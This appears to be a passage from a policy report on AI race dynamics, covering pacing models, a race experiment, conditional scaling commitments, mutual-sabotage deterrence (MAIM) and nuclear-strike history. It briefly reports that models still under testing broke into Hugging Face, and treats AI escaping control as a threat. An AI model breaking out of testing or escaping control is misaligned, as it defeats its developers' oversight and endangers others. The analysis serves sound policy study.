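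Secrecy makes pacing harder. In an extension of the model, each firm's new capabilities stay hidden, and bring neither profit nor danger, until it deploys them. If Boris starts racing, Anna can't tell until he deploys his first hidden system, and by then he has more advanced ones waiting. With a one-year lag, he gains a lead equal to half a year of full-speed progress, which Anna can't eliminate even if she starts racing too.

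Pacing therefore survives only if the lag is short enough. With the same invented numbers, the limit is about 3 months at a hazard of 13 percent a year, 14 months at 15 percent and four and a half years at 20 percent. At 25 percent or more, pacing survives any lag. Secrecy does the most harm when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile.

In this model, a shorter lag never makes pacing harder, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* faster news could destroy an agreement to stop. The results differ because neither firm here suspects the other of being a crazy type, and a firm that has slowed down can speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag. Their assumption that hidden systems are harmless until deployment looks too optimistic after July 2026, when models that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face.

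### An AI race in the laboratory

Real people might not reason like the firms in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and had each run a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, or 50 in a tie.

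A winner who had played unsafe risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. If they had played unsafe in every round, the chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. If they had done so in half the rounds, the chance was half that. The loser faced no setback.

The payoffs give players a reason to worry about each other. In a typical nine-round game with a maximum risk of 60 percent, a player facing a rival who always plays safe can expect 59 points from always playing safe and about 49 from always playing unsafe. Against a rival who always plays unsafe, the player can expect 5 points from always playing safe and about 27 from always playing unsafe (assuming that one player's setback doesn't affect the other's prize). If these are the only two plans available, the better one depends on what the rival does.

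Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two predictions before collecting the data, and neither held up. Players did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. A separate test of each person's willingness to gamble also did not predict how often they played unsafe. The researchers added the 10 percent version later.

They then looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round on. The clearest was that, among players who were level with their rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were 80 to 90 percent higher if the rival had just played unsafe. Players who began with an unsafe move also tended to make more unsafe moves later.

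The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had played safe, each step that a player was ahead reduced their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another that left out players' opening moves. The effect disappeared for players who had just played unsafe against a safe rival.

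Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that none of these patterns proves that one player's choice caused the other's, because each decision depends on everything that happened earlier in the game. They also built a simulation in which successful strategies spread. It favoured always playing unsafe when the risk was lowest, and starting safe and then copying the rival when the risk was highest. But the simulation matched the data best when players' success had little influence on which strategies spread, so it only modestly supports the idea that people were calculating their best response.

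The risk was also private, since an unsafe player could win a prize that the other player wanted but could not cause the other a setback. The experiment therefore suggests that people may take risks with their own earnings when a competitor does, but it didn't test whether they would match a rival as quickly if doing so endangered everyone.

### Shared losses with known and unknown thresholds

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) reports experiments in which groups of ten could contribute money to prevent a loss that would hit every member. When the players knew exactly how much they had to raise, most groups avoided the loss. When they knew only that the target lay within a wide range, cooperation collapsed. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made much less difference.

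To see why, suppose each of ten people will lose €15 unless the group raises enough money. If they know the target and are €1 short, whoever gives the last euro saves €15 by giving €1. But if the target is equally likely to be anywhere within a €100 range, another euro reduces the chance of the loss by only 1 percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the giver and €1.50 to the whole group, so everyone would prefer that someone else pay.

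In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range in which the tipping point could lie. Groups often avoided the loss when the range was narrow, but almost never when it was wide. AI developers are probably closer to the groups with a wide range, since nobody knows at what level of capability a system would escape control. All of them could accept that a catastrophic level exists and still fail to stop before reaching it. Their position may be even harder, because the players in the experiment were not also competing for a lead.

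### Promises that depend on rivals

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause that didn't depend on what its competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The replacement, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), makes delay depend on what competitors do. This provision covers "highly capable" models, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

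If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon build such a model, it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic also promises to delay if it has "strong evidence that all competitors" who have such models, or are close to having them, can make strong safety arguments of their own. In that case it will "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors". It will try to match a competitor's better safeguard whenever the cost is comparable, but it doesn't promise to delay in order to do so.

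Anthropic has made no promise to delay when a competitor is close behind and may or may not be careful. Suspicion matters most in that situation, which may be the usual one. The company concedes that it often won't know whether one of these conditions holds, and that it will then have to rely on its own judgement. The requirement for evidence about all competitors is also hard to meet. Someone who was 90 percent sure that each of four rivals was careful could be only 66 percent sure that all four were, assuming the rivals acted independently.

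Some checks remain even without a promise to delay. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because other companies' systems pose similar risks, it must publish its reasoning and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

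OpenAI's provision, announced in April 2025, has the opposite default. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and keep safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism.

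If the two companies keep to these texts, they should react differently to a rumour about a reckless rival. The rumour could leave Anthropic without the strong evidence that would oblige it to delay. It would not by itself allow OpenAI to weaken its standards, because OpenAI has to confirm an actual release. But once a reckless company releases a dangerous system, OpenAI's provision could allow a more careful company to lower its standards in response. OpenAI would judge for itself whether the conditions had been met, and it has a commercial interest in that decision.

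A good argument for conditional promises is that a promise to hold back alone may not be believable. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, a rational firm will, under some conditions, hold back only if its rival does. A promise to match careful rivals is easier to keep, and it gives those rivals a reason to publish evidence of their care. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defender who had pushed for Anthropic's change also argued that it was smaller than it looked. Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, and earlier versions had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The defender accepted that Anthropic had still given the impression that it was committing itself to pause alone.

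In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic replied that Anthropic could have stated such a condition directly, and called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". If rivals believe a company's promise to stop regardless of what others do, they needn't fear that company. By contrast, if Anna and Boris each promise to stop on receiving strong evidence that the other has stopped, both could keep racing forever without breaking their word.

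Anna could try to end such a deadlock with a short pause that doesn't depend on any evidence about Boris. The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, so she could try one without necessarily losing the race, and unlike the stops in *Racing to Ruin*, she could reverse it. The pause has to last long enough for Boris to notice and respond, and for Anna to see his response. If his most advanced work is secret, she may resume too early because she can't see that he has slowed down.

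## Deterring reckless AI projects with threats of sabotage

A pause may persuade a rival who would rather slow down, but it won't affect one who doesn't mind a catastrophe. Anna may still be able to deter such a rival by threatening something he does mind losing. A growth maximizer wants data centres, money and power. Even if Boris counts a destroyed world as a draw, he would hate to lose his data centres while Anna kept hers.

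A company that attacked a competitor's data centre would be committing a crime, so threats of sabotage have to come from governments. Suppose that Anna and Boris each run a state.

*Deterrence by denial* discourages an action by making it likely to fail, while *deterrence by punishment* threatens enough harm to outweigh the gains even if the action succeeds. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research group that favours stopping advanced AI development, gives arming an ally against invasion as an example of denial and threatening the invader with economic sanctions as an example of punishment. To deny Boris a dangerous AI, Anna has to find his project and be able to stop it. To punish him, she needs a target he values and the will to hit it even when doing so no longer prevents anything. Either kind of deterrence works only if Boris knows what would trigger her response, believes she would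 carry it out, and cares enough about the consequences to change his plans.

Blocking the risky method may not be enough to deter Boris from trying it. In the 20-year example, he expected 0.60 of everything if he alone used the method and 0.50 if nobody did. If sabotage put him back at 0.50 before the method had done any good or harm, he would lose nothing by trying. But if it also left him 0.10 worse off, perhaps because he had spent money on buildings that were now useless, a 50 percent chance of sabotage would be enough to deter him. If he counted a destroyed world as a draw, he would have more to gain from the method, and Anna would need about a 65 percent chance of sabotaging it.

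### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states will end up making such threats whether or not anyone plans it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. A state that controlled a *superintelligence*, an AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might dominate every other state, and a state that lost control of one might destroy them all. A state's rivals therefore have a reason to disable its project before it succeeds, and if every state expects this, none should dare to race. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

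The threat of sabotage applies to careful projects as well as reckless ones. If Anna were about to build a superintelligence that reliably obeyed her, Boris would have a strong reason to sabotage it. Being cautious would not protect her unless she could also convince him that she wouldn't use the superintelligence against him.

States would escalate in steps, starting with espionage and covert sabotage, then moving to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, and finally threatening targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down. To keep this stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain in advance what would provoke each step and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. States would also have to distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that only serves customers, eventually with the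 help of inspections.

Michael Mazarr, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, thinks this gets the nuclear comparison backwards. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he points out that peace in the Cold War rested on each side's ability to retaliate after being attacked, which made it pointless to strike first, whereas MAIM relies on striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that the two doctrines work differently and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They say that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor proof of who was responsible, because the prospect of sabotage discourages a project whoever carries it out. That is true of deterrence by denial, but a government that doesn't know who attacked it doesn't know whom to negotiate with and may blame the wrong country.

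### Whether a lead would be decisive

States will take these risks only if they fear what a rival's AI could do. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney give reasons to doubt that superintelligence would bring world domination. China was only about six months behind the United States when they wrote, and might steal whatever it could not build. Nuclear weapons might also remain usable against a state with far better AI. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and in some fields long before others, so that no single moment gives one side absolute power.

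Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of a few months could become enormous once AI systems do all the work of developing better AI systems, a process they call an *intelligence recursion*. They argue that because the leading companies are planning for this, states can't base their security on the hope that it won't happen.

The fear of a reckless project doesn't depend on the outcome of this argument. If Boris's untested AI could escape control and kill everyone, Anna would want to stop it even if success would give him only a six-month lead. But she would have to believe in that danger, which is harder to demonstrate than the number of chips he owns.

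### Whether anyone would see it in time

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that what states can most easily watch is a poor measure of progress. Satellite images can reveal data centres but not better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed much less computing power than American ones. Progress might also come too fast for spies to report it in time, or from a laboratory they weren't watching. A spy who learns enough to judge a project may also have learned enough to copy it, so the target has good reason to treat espionage as theft.

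A state might miss a breakthrough, or it might attack a rival that is only stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service. As an invented example, suppose that one large project in 20 is dangerous, and that Anna's intelligence agency flags 90 percent of the dangerous projects but also 10 percent of the harmless ones. If she attacks every project it flags, about two-thirds of her targets will be harmless, but if she waits for better evidence, she may be too late to stop a dangerous one.

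A clear *red line*, a step that a state has said it will not tolerate, would reduce the guesswork. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help. MIRI objects that this leaves almost no margin for error, since recursion could lead to dominance before anyone responded. A developer could also approach the line gradually, with each new model automating a little more research than the last, so that no single increase looks like a reason to attack. Drawing the line earlier is difficult because capabilities advance together. A model that is better at ordinary programming, for example, is usually better at AI research too.

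Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also deny that a red line must be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has shut down the American power grid. If talks don't make the limits clear, early acts of sabotage can.

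The power grid is an easier case, though, because everyone would know that it had gone down, even if they weren't sure how the United States would respond. With AI research, both the target and the attacker may also doubt that the target has done anything to provoke a response. That doubt makes it easier to attack the wrong project, even though uncertainty about the response can make a rival careful.

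Inspections would help with this, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular, because Anna can't credibly threaten to act when Boris crosses a line if she needs his permission to see whether he has crossed it. She could instead threaten something she can already see, such as assets unrelated to AI, but that would be closer to blackmail. MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier instead, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power, even though this would delay some of AI's benefits.

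### Whether sabotage would stop it

Hendrycks and Khoja think advanced AI projects are easy to disrupt. These projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that they would be hard to put underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and the best chips come from a few fragile supply chains.

MIRI expects sabotage to delay a reckless AI project rather than defeat it. Developers can restore the last good version of a damaged model, and they would probably notice an attack on their hardware and stop it before it reached most of their machines. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state can rebuild destroyed data centres. In two tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other in secret, and both continued their projects more slowly. Mazarr says that neither country could physically attack the hundreds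 of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Minor sabotage, repeated often, might still keep Boris from pulling ahead. Losing 25 days every year could reduce his growth by as much as his risky method increases it. The delays wouldn't make him more careful, and he might skip more tests to recover the lost time.

He could also spread his computing over many sites or move it into protected buildings. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this would take money and time away from the race and reveal his intentions to everyone. But these defenses would also remove the milder ways of stopping him. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missiles.

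This is why supporters of MAIM want states to leave their AI projects vulnerable on purpose. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* lists two policies that someone who preferred MAIM to an American race might adopt: building data centres in remote places and stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity. The second could reduce the risk from one reckless state, but it would also make it easier for criminals and terrorists to steal a dangerous model.

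### Whether the threat is believable

Boris can threaten to retaliate if Anna attacks. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American government's 2018 review of nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might reasonably prefer some risk of American domination to some risk of nuclear war. Governments also regard training an AI model as normal and bombing a data centre as an act of war, so the attacker would look like the aggressor.

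That second obstacle may be shrinking. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. According to OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), the think tank CNAS has since raised the possibility of striking Chinese data centres to stop China from developing human-level AI first. But neither example involves a government threatening a nuclear power, and critics widely condemned the CNAS proposal as reckless.

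Hendrycks and Khoja say that norms will change as officials understand what superintelligence could do. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. A state can also prove its resolve gradually, starting with acts too small to justify a war.

Even a believable threat might not work. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr pointed out in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in or suffers an attack, so it may as well continue. This is the weakness of pure denial in the example with Boris. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats would still be useful against a state determined to race, because it would have to spend money protecting itself and might choose less dangerous methods. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know how determined it was. These are real benefits, but slowing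 a reckless project and learning about it is less than deterring it.

Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument, taking the United States as the leader and China as the state making the threats. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, he thinks it 60 percent likely that China would take action that delayed American development by at least six months. If China did, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 percent. These are one analyst's judgements, but they show that moderate doubts about each step can make the whole sequence unlikely.

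### Whether it invites war

Rehman and colleagues feared that MAIM would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watthe other so anxiously that it might attack by mistake. Arnold describes how an attack could happen even if neither side wanted a war. If Anna thinks that Boris will attack once he believes she is close to superintelligence, she has a reason to attack before he reaches that conclusion, and Boris knows this. Rendall and colleagues point out that secret sabotage adds another danger. A state may enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack has already weakened it, so both sides may expect to win.

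Hendrycks and Khoja argue that these dangers come from the race itself, since states would have reasons to attack each other's projects even without MAIM. They add that agreed escalation ladders would make the attacks less likely to get out of hand. They are probably right that the temptation would exist anyway, but keeping both sides' data centres exposed strengthens it by making a first strike more effective.

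Mazarr instead wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to protect and disperse their systems so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making AI systems more resilient. This approach looks safer than MAIM if superintelligence arrives as gradually as Mazarr expects. But if one careless project could end in disaster, protecting everyone's data centres would protect that project too.

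A July 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project combines the threat with an agreement. Its *AI 2040: Plan A* calls on the United States and China to jointly pause advanced AI research, as Semafor reported, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes it as relying on threats to sabotage or destroy data centres. According to the summary in *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two governments would track 98.5 percent of AI chips at audited sites. A missing shipment of chips is much easier to recognize than an intelligence recursion, so tracking chips comes close to the earlier red line that MIRI wanted. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that tracking chips doesn't settle who keeps the technological lead, and that Washington is least likely to accept the concessions most likely to attract China.

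### Threats that leave something to chance

Anna could threaten Boris with a war that would destroy them both, but he might not believe she would choose her own death. The economist Thomas Schelling offered a solution in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A state that would never deliberately start a nuclear war can still take steps that might lead to one by accident or misjudgement. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. Similarly, a man who threatens to sink a boat unless his companion rows is hard to believe, but he can rock the boat and create a real risk that it sinks.

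In a contest of sabotage threats, the side willing to accept more risk of a shared disaster wins. This seems to give recklessness a second advantage, separate from faster growth, because someone who doesn't mind the disaster can raise the risk as much as they like.

The 20-year example suggests that it is not so simple. Suppose either Boris gives up his risky method and they share everything equally, or Anna lets him continue. Until one of them gives way, the risk of a war that would destroy everything keeps rising. Each will hold out until the accumulated risk reaches

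1 − (value of giving way) / (value of prevailing).

Anna again gets 90 percent of what she values from survival alone, and Boris wants only influence and scores a destroyed world as zero.

| Chance that Boris's method destroys everything | Most risk of war Anna accepts | Most risk of war Boris accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 32% |
| 5% | 7% | 28% |
| 18% | 20% | 16% |
| 30% | 32% | 2% |

When the method is harmless, Anna gives way almost at once, because holding out would risk her life for a larger share of the world. As the method becomes more dangerous, giving way becomes dangerous too, so she has more reason to hold out. Boris has less reason to hold out, because the method is more likely to ruin him. Above about a 16 percent chance of disaster, Anna, the cautious actor, will accept more risk of war than Boris, the growth maximizer.

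So Anna can credibly run a risk of war if she thinks the project is very dangerous and Boris knows she thinks so. If he is an optimist, he may hold out longer than she does. Suppose she puts the chance of disaster at 18 percent and he puts it at 2 percent. She will accept about a 20 percent risk of war, and he will accept 30. Better evidence of the danger would weaken his resolve, unless he counts a destroyed world as a draw. In that case he would accept any risk of war, and Anna can't win a contest of shared risk against him.

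She may not be able to tell which Boris she faces, and he has good reason to look as indifferent as possible. She could try to look equally determined by handing the decision to an automatic system that would attack if he crossed the line. He could do the same, and then nobody could stop a war that began with a false alarm.

Winning could also be nearly as bad for Anna as losing. If the method has an 18 percent chance of destroying everything and Boris gives way only when the risk of war reaches 16 percent, she has accepted almost as much danger as she avoided. The threat makes her much safer only if he gives way early. When each side knows how far the other will go, the less determined one should give way immediately, but two governments that are guessing at each other's limits may raise the risk of war a long way before either learns that it should have stopped.

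A forum post, *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, makes the stronger claim that MAIM never settles into an equilibrium. This can't be right for every version, because any game with finitely many players and choices has an equilibrium if the players may choose at random. A more serious possibility is that the equilibrium includes some attacks. Fudenberg and Koh's formal 2026 models don't resolve this, because each firm can change only its own speed and can't sabotage the other.

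Those models do include a milder threat. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows how the prospect of both firms racing again can give each a reason to keep to a safe pace now. To carry out this threat, Anna would only have to start racing again, not attack anyone, and she could stop if Boris slowed down. But racing would endanger her too, so this is still a threat of shared risk, and it wouldn't deter Boris if he were going to race anyway.

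To deter a reckless AI developer, a more cautious rival must threaten a loss that falls on the developer alone and that the rival would not be afraid to inflict. Covert sabotage comes closest, because it can damage the project with less risk of war than a missile strike. States have already used sabotage and air strikes against nuclear programmes in Iraq and Iran, and that history can partly answer whether sabotage would delay an AI project by more than a few months.

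## What sabotage and preventive strikes did to nuclear programmes

In 1981 Israel bombed a nuclear reactor that France was building for Iraq. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later estimated that this delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by up to 15 years. Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, argues that the strike did not substantially delay the programme and may even have sped it up. The success of a strike is hard to judge partly because it can delay the programme it hits, make the owner more or less determined, and discourage other governments from starting their own. It may succeed in one of these respects and fail in the others.

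Suppose Boris runs a state that is ten years from a bomb, and a strike destroys work that would take four years to repeat. At his old pace, he would now need 14 years. If the attack makes him work 40 percent faster, he still finishes in ten years. If he doubles his pace, he finishes in seven, three years sooner than he would have without the attack.

### When states attack and how much delay they cause

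Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, another's nuclear facilities. This was much more likely between states that had a history of violent conflict (coefficient 2.845, standard error 1.006). An association this strong would rarely arise by chance. Other researchers later reproduced the result from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but doesn't test the explanation.

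An earlier version of the study, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), found that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. But Fuhrmann reports in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that the United States left Chinese and North Korean facilities alone partly because of the likely military consequences. India called off an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant partly because officials expected condemnation. Perhaps leaders plan attacks despite such fears, which later stop some of them from launching them.

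A companion study by the same two researchers examined how well 16 attacks on nuclear programmes between 1942 and 2007 worked. Peacetime attacks caused modest delays. Wartime attacks had less effect, because they often missed or the attackers didn't know where the important sites were. But *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts only two peacetime strikes in that period, Israel's attacks on Iraq and Syria, so the peacetime finding rests on very few cases.

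Iraq and Syria were also unusually easy targets, since each had one main facility. Other governments seriously considered attacking China, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa but did not, and all four later built bombs. Strikes on them might have achieved less than those on Iraq and Syria. The successful attacks also came long before a bomb was close, when the evidence of a threat was weakest and an attack was hardest to justify legally.

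### Heavy water in Norway

Germany's wartime reactor research needed heavy water, which slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The only source was the Norsk Hydro plant in occupied Norway. A British commando raid failed in 1942, and the Germans killed the survivors. Norwegian commandos blew up the production equipment in February 1943, but the plant was working again within months. In November Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on it, and Germany lost a few more months of production. When Germany tried to ship the remaining heavy water home in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it.

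The Allies had to attack repeatedly, even though their target was a single plant with no substitute. They could do so because they were already at war with Germany and had little further retaliation to fear. The attacks probably had little effect on Germany's progress towards a bomb, since by 1942, unknown to the Allies, the German army no longer expected to have one in time for the war.

### The dispute over Osirak

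Israel tried sabotage before it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. According to Reiter, Israeli agents damaged the reactor's cores in France in 1979 and may have murdered three engineers. Iranian aircraft hit the site in 1980 but did little damage. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli fighters destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, before it started operating.

Reiter collects estimates of how much plutonium this reactor could have produced, ranging from 1 kilogram a year (the CIA's estimate) to 8 kilograms (Israel's). The most sophisticated bomb design needed about 5 kilograms, so at those rates Iraq would have needed between seven and a half months and five years to make enough for one bomb.

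Iraq would also have had to do this without anyone noticing. Reiter estimates that the work would have required about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool, with French technicians on site every day. The reactor would have used more fuel than normal, and France, which supplied the fuel, could have stopped deliveries. *Israel’s 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam’s nuclear* (Daragahi, 2021) describes leaked documents about secret French plans to keep Iraq from getting the bomb.

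After the strike, Saddam Hussein released a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and told him to build a weapon in secret. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. It switched to *enrichment*, which increases the share of uranium atoms that can sustain a nuclear explosion. In 1990 Jafar expected to have enough enriched uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994.

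These dates allow a rough estimate of the delay. If the reactor had started at the end of 1981 and Iraq had diverted plutonium unnoticed, Iraq could have had 5 kilograms of plutonium between 1982 and 1986. In that case, the strike would have delayed the material for a bomb by roughly 6 to 12 years. But if inspectors or French technicians would have caught the diversion, Iraq couldn't have used the reactor to get a bomb, so destroying it caused no delay. Iraqi engineers still hadn't solved several problems of bomb design by 1991, so even with plutonium in the early 1980s, Saddam wouldn't have had a weapon straight away.

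Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) and found that the attack on Osirak set off a covert weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. A decade later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

Defenders of the strike emphasize the slower route. Jeremy Tamsett, whose argument Reiter disputes, thinks Iraq's failure to build a bomb by 1991 shows that the attack worked. Amos Yadlin (2018) also says in *The Begin Doctrine* that the strikes on Iraq and Syria delayed both programmes much longer than the technical damage would suggest. Yadlin was one of the pilots in 1981, so he is well informed but not neutral.

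Captured Iraqi records raise a different problem for the claim that the strike created the threat. Brands and Palkki (2011), in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb*, conclude that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons mainly to fight a conventional war against Israel without facing a nuclear attack. Israel Hayom's discussion of their work dates his remarks about such weapons to the years from 1978 until the strike. He could have wanted a bomb before 1981 without having organized a serious effort to build one. On that reading, he already had the ambition, and the strike gave him a reason to spend far more on it and to hide the work.

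Israel could not repeat its success because it didn't know where the new sites were. Soviet intelligence officers had taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse them. Iraq did not strike back in 1981, when it was already at war with Iran, but it fired missiles towards Israel's Dimona nuclear plant in 1991. The Gulf War that year interrupted Iraq's enrichment programme, and later inspections kept Iraq from resuming it. The time Israel had gained proved valuable, but nobody could have known in 1981 that Saddam would invade Kuwait.

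### Syria's abandoned reactor

Syria was building a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help when Israel destroyed it in September 2007. As in Iraq, the reactor had not yet started, and the programme depended on that one main facility. Unlike Iraq, Syria gave up. It bulldozed the remains, did not retaliate, and is not known to have rebuilt the reactor elsewhere. Israel did not publicly admit the attack until 2018, which made it easier for Syria's rulers not to respond.

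The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests why Syria and Iraq reacted differently. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may find rebuilding too expensive, and foreign suppliers may refuse to help. A state that is further along may give up or try harder. A state that can already produce its own bomb material can rebuild faster and has more invested in continuing. Syria's reaction fits this pattern but is weak evidence about the long term, because the civil war that began in 2011 would have made building a new reactor almost impossible.

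### Stuxnet

Sabotage can also damage a nuclear programme without destroying its buildings. Stuxnet, malware that researchers widely attribute to the United States and Israel, changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while showing operators normal readings. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed, and the wrong speed can break them. The malware probably destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009.

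American officials later estimated that Stuxnet delayed Iran's programme by 18 months to two years. Sceptics put the delay close to zero, because Iran replaced the broken centrifuges and its output of enriched uranium continued to grow. The higher estimate could still be right if Iran would otherwise have expanded faster, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the attack. Once security researchers had described the malware in 2010, Iran could remove it, so a second attack needed new code. American prosecutors later charged Iranian hackers with attacking banks' websites. Those attacks may have been retaliation, but a bombing raid might have provoked a far larger response.

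### Iran in 2025 and 2026

By June 2025 Iran had an advanced nuclear programme that outsiders had watched for more than 20 years, with facilities in several places, some deep underground. In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps had thought an attack less likely than the press implied, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly. The two countries first did so in 2024, when they exchanged air and missile strikes. On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined on 22 June. American forces used 14 of their largest conventional bombs and about two dozen cruise missiles, according to MP-IDSA's *The Israel–Iran War and the Nuclear Factor*. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar.

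Early estimates of the delay differed widely, and CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* discusses whether the strikes set Iran back months or years. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme* describes the damage in more detail. The attacks probably destroyed many of Iran's roughly 18,000 operating centrifuges and its only plant for turning uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. Israel killed an estimated 11 to 20 nuclear scientists. But nearly 4,000 other centrifuges were not running before the attack and may have survived. Iran also had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for nine or ten bombs if enriched further to about 90 percent. Most of it probably lies under the bombed site at Isfahan.

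The attack also reduced what the rest of the world knew about the programme. Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. That November, the Associated Press' *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons grade* reported that the agency had lost track of the enriched uranium at the bombed sites. In February 2026, Iran told the agency that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). Talks in Geneva on 26 February ended without a deal. Two days later the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again and hit more nuclear facilities.

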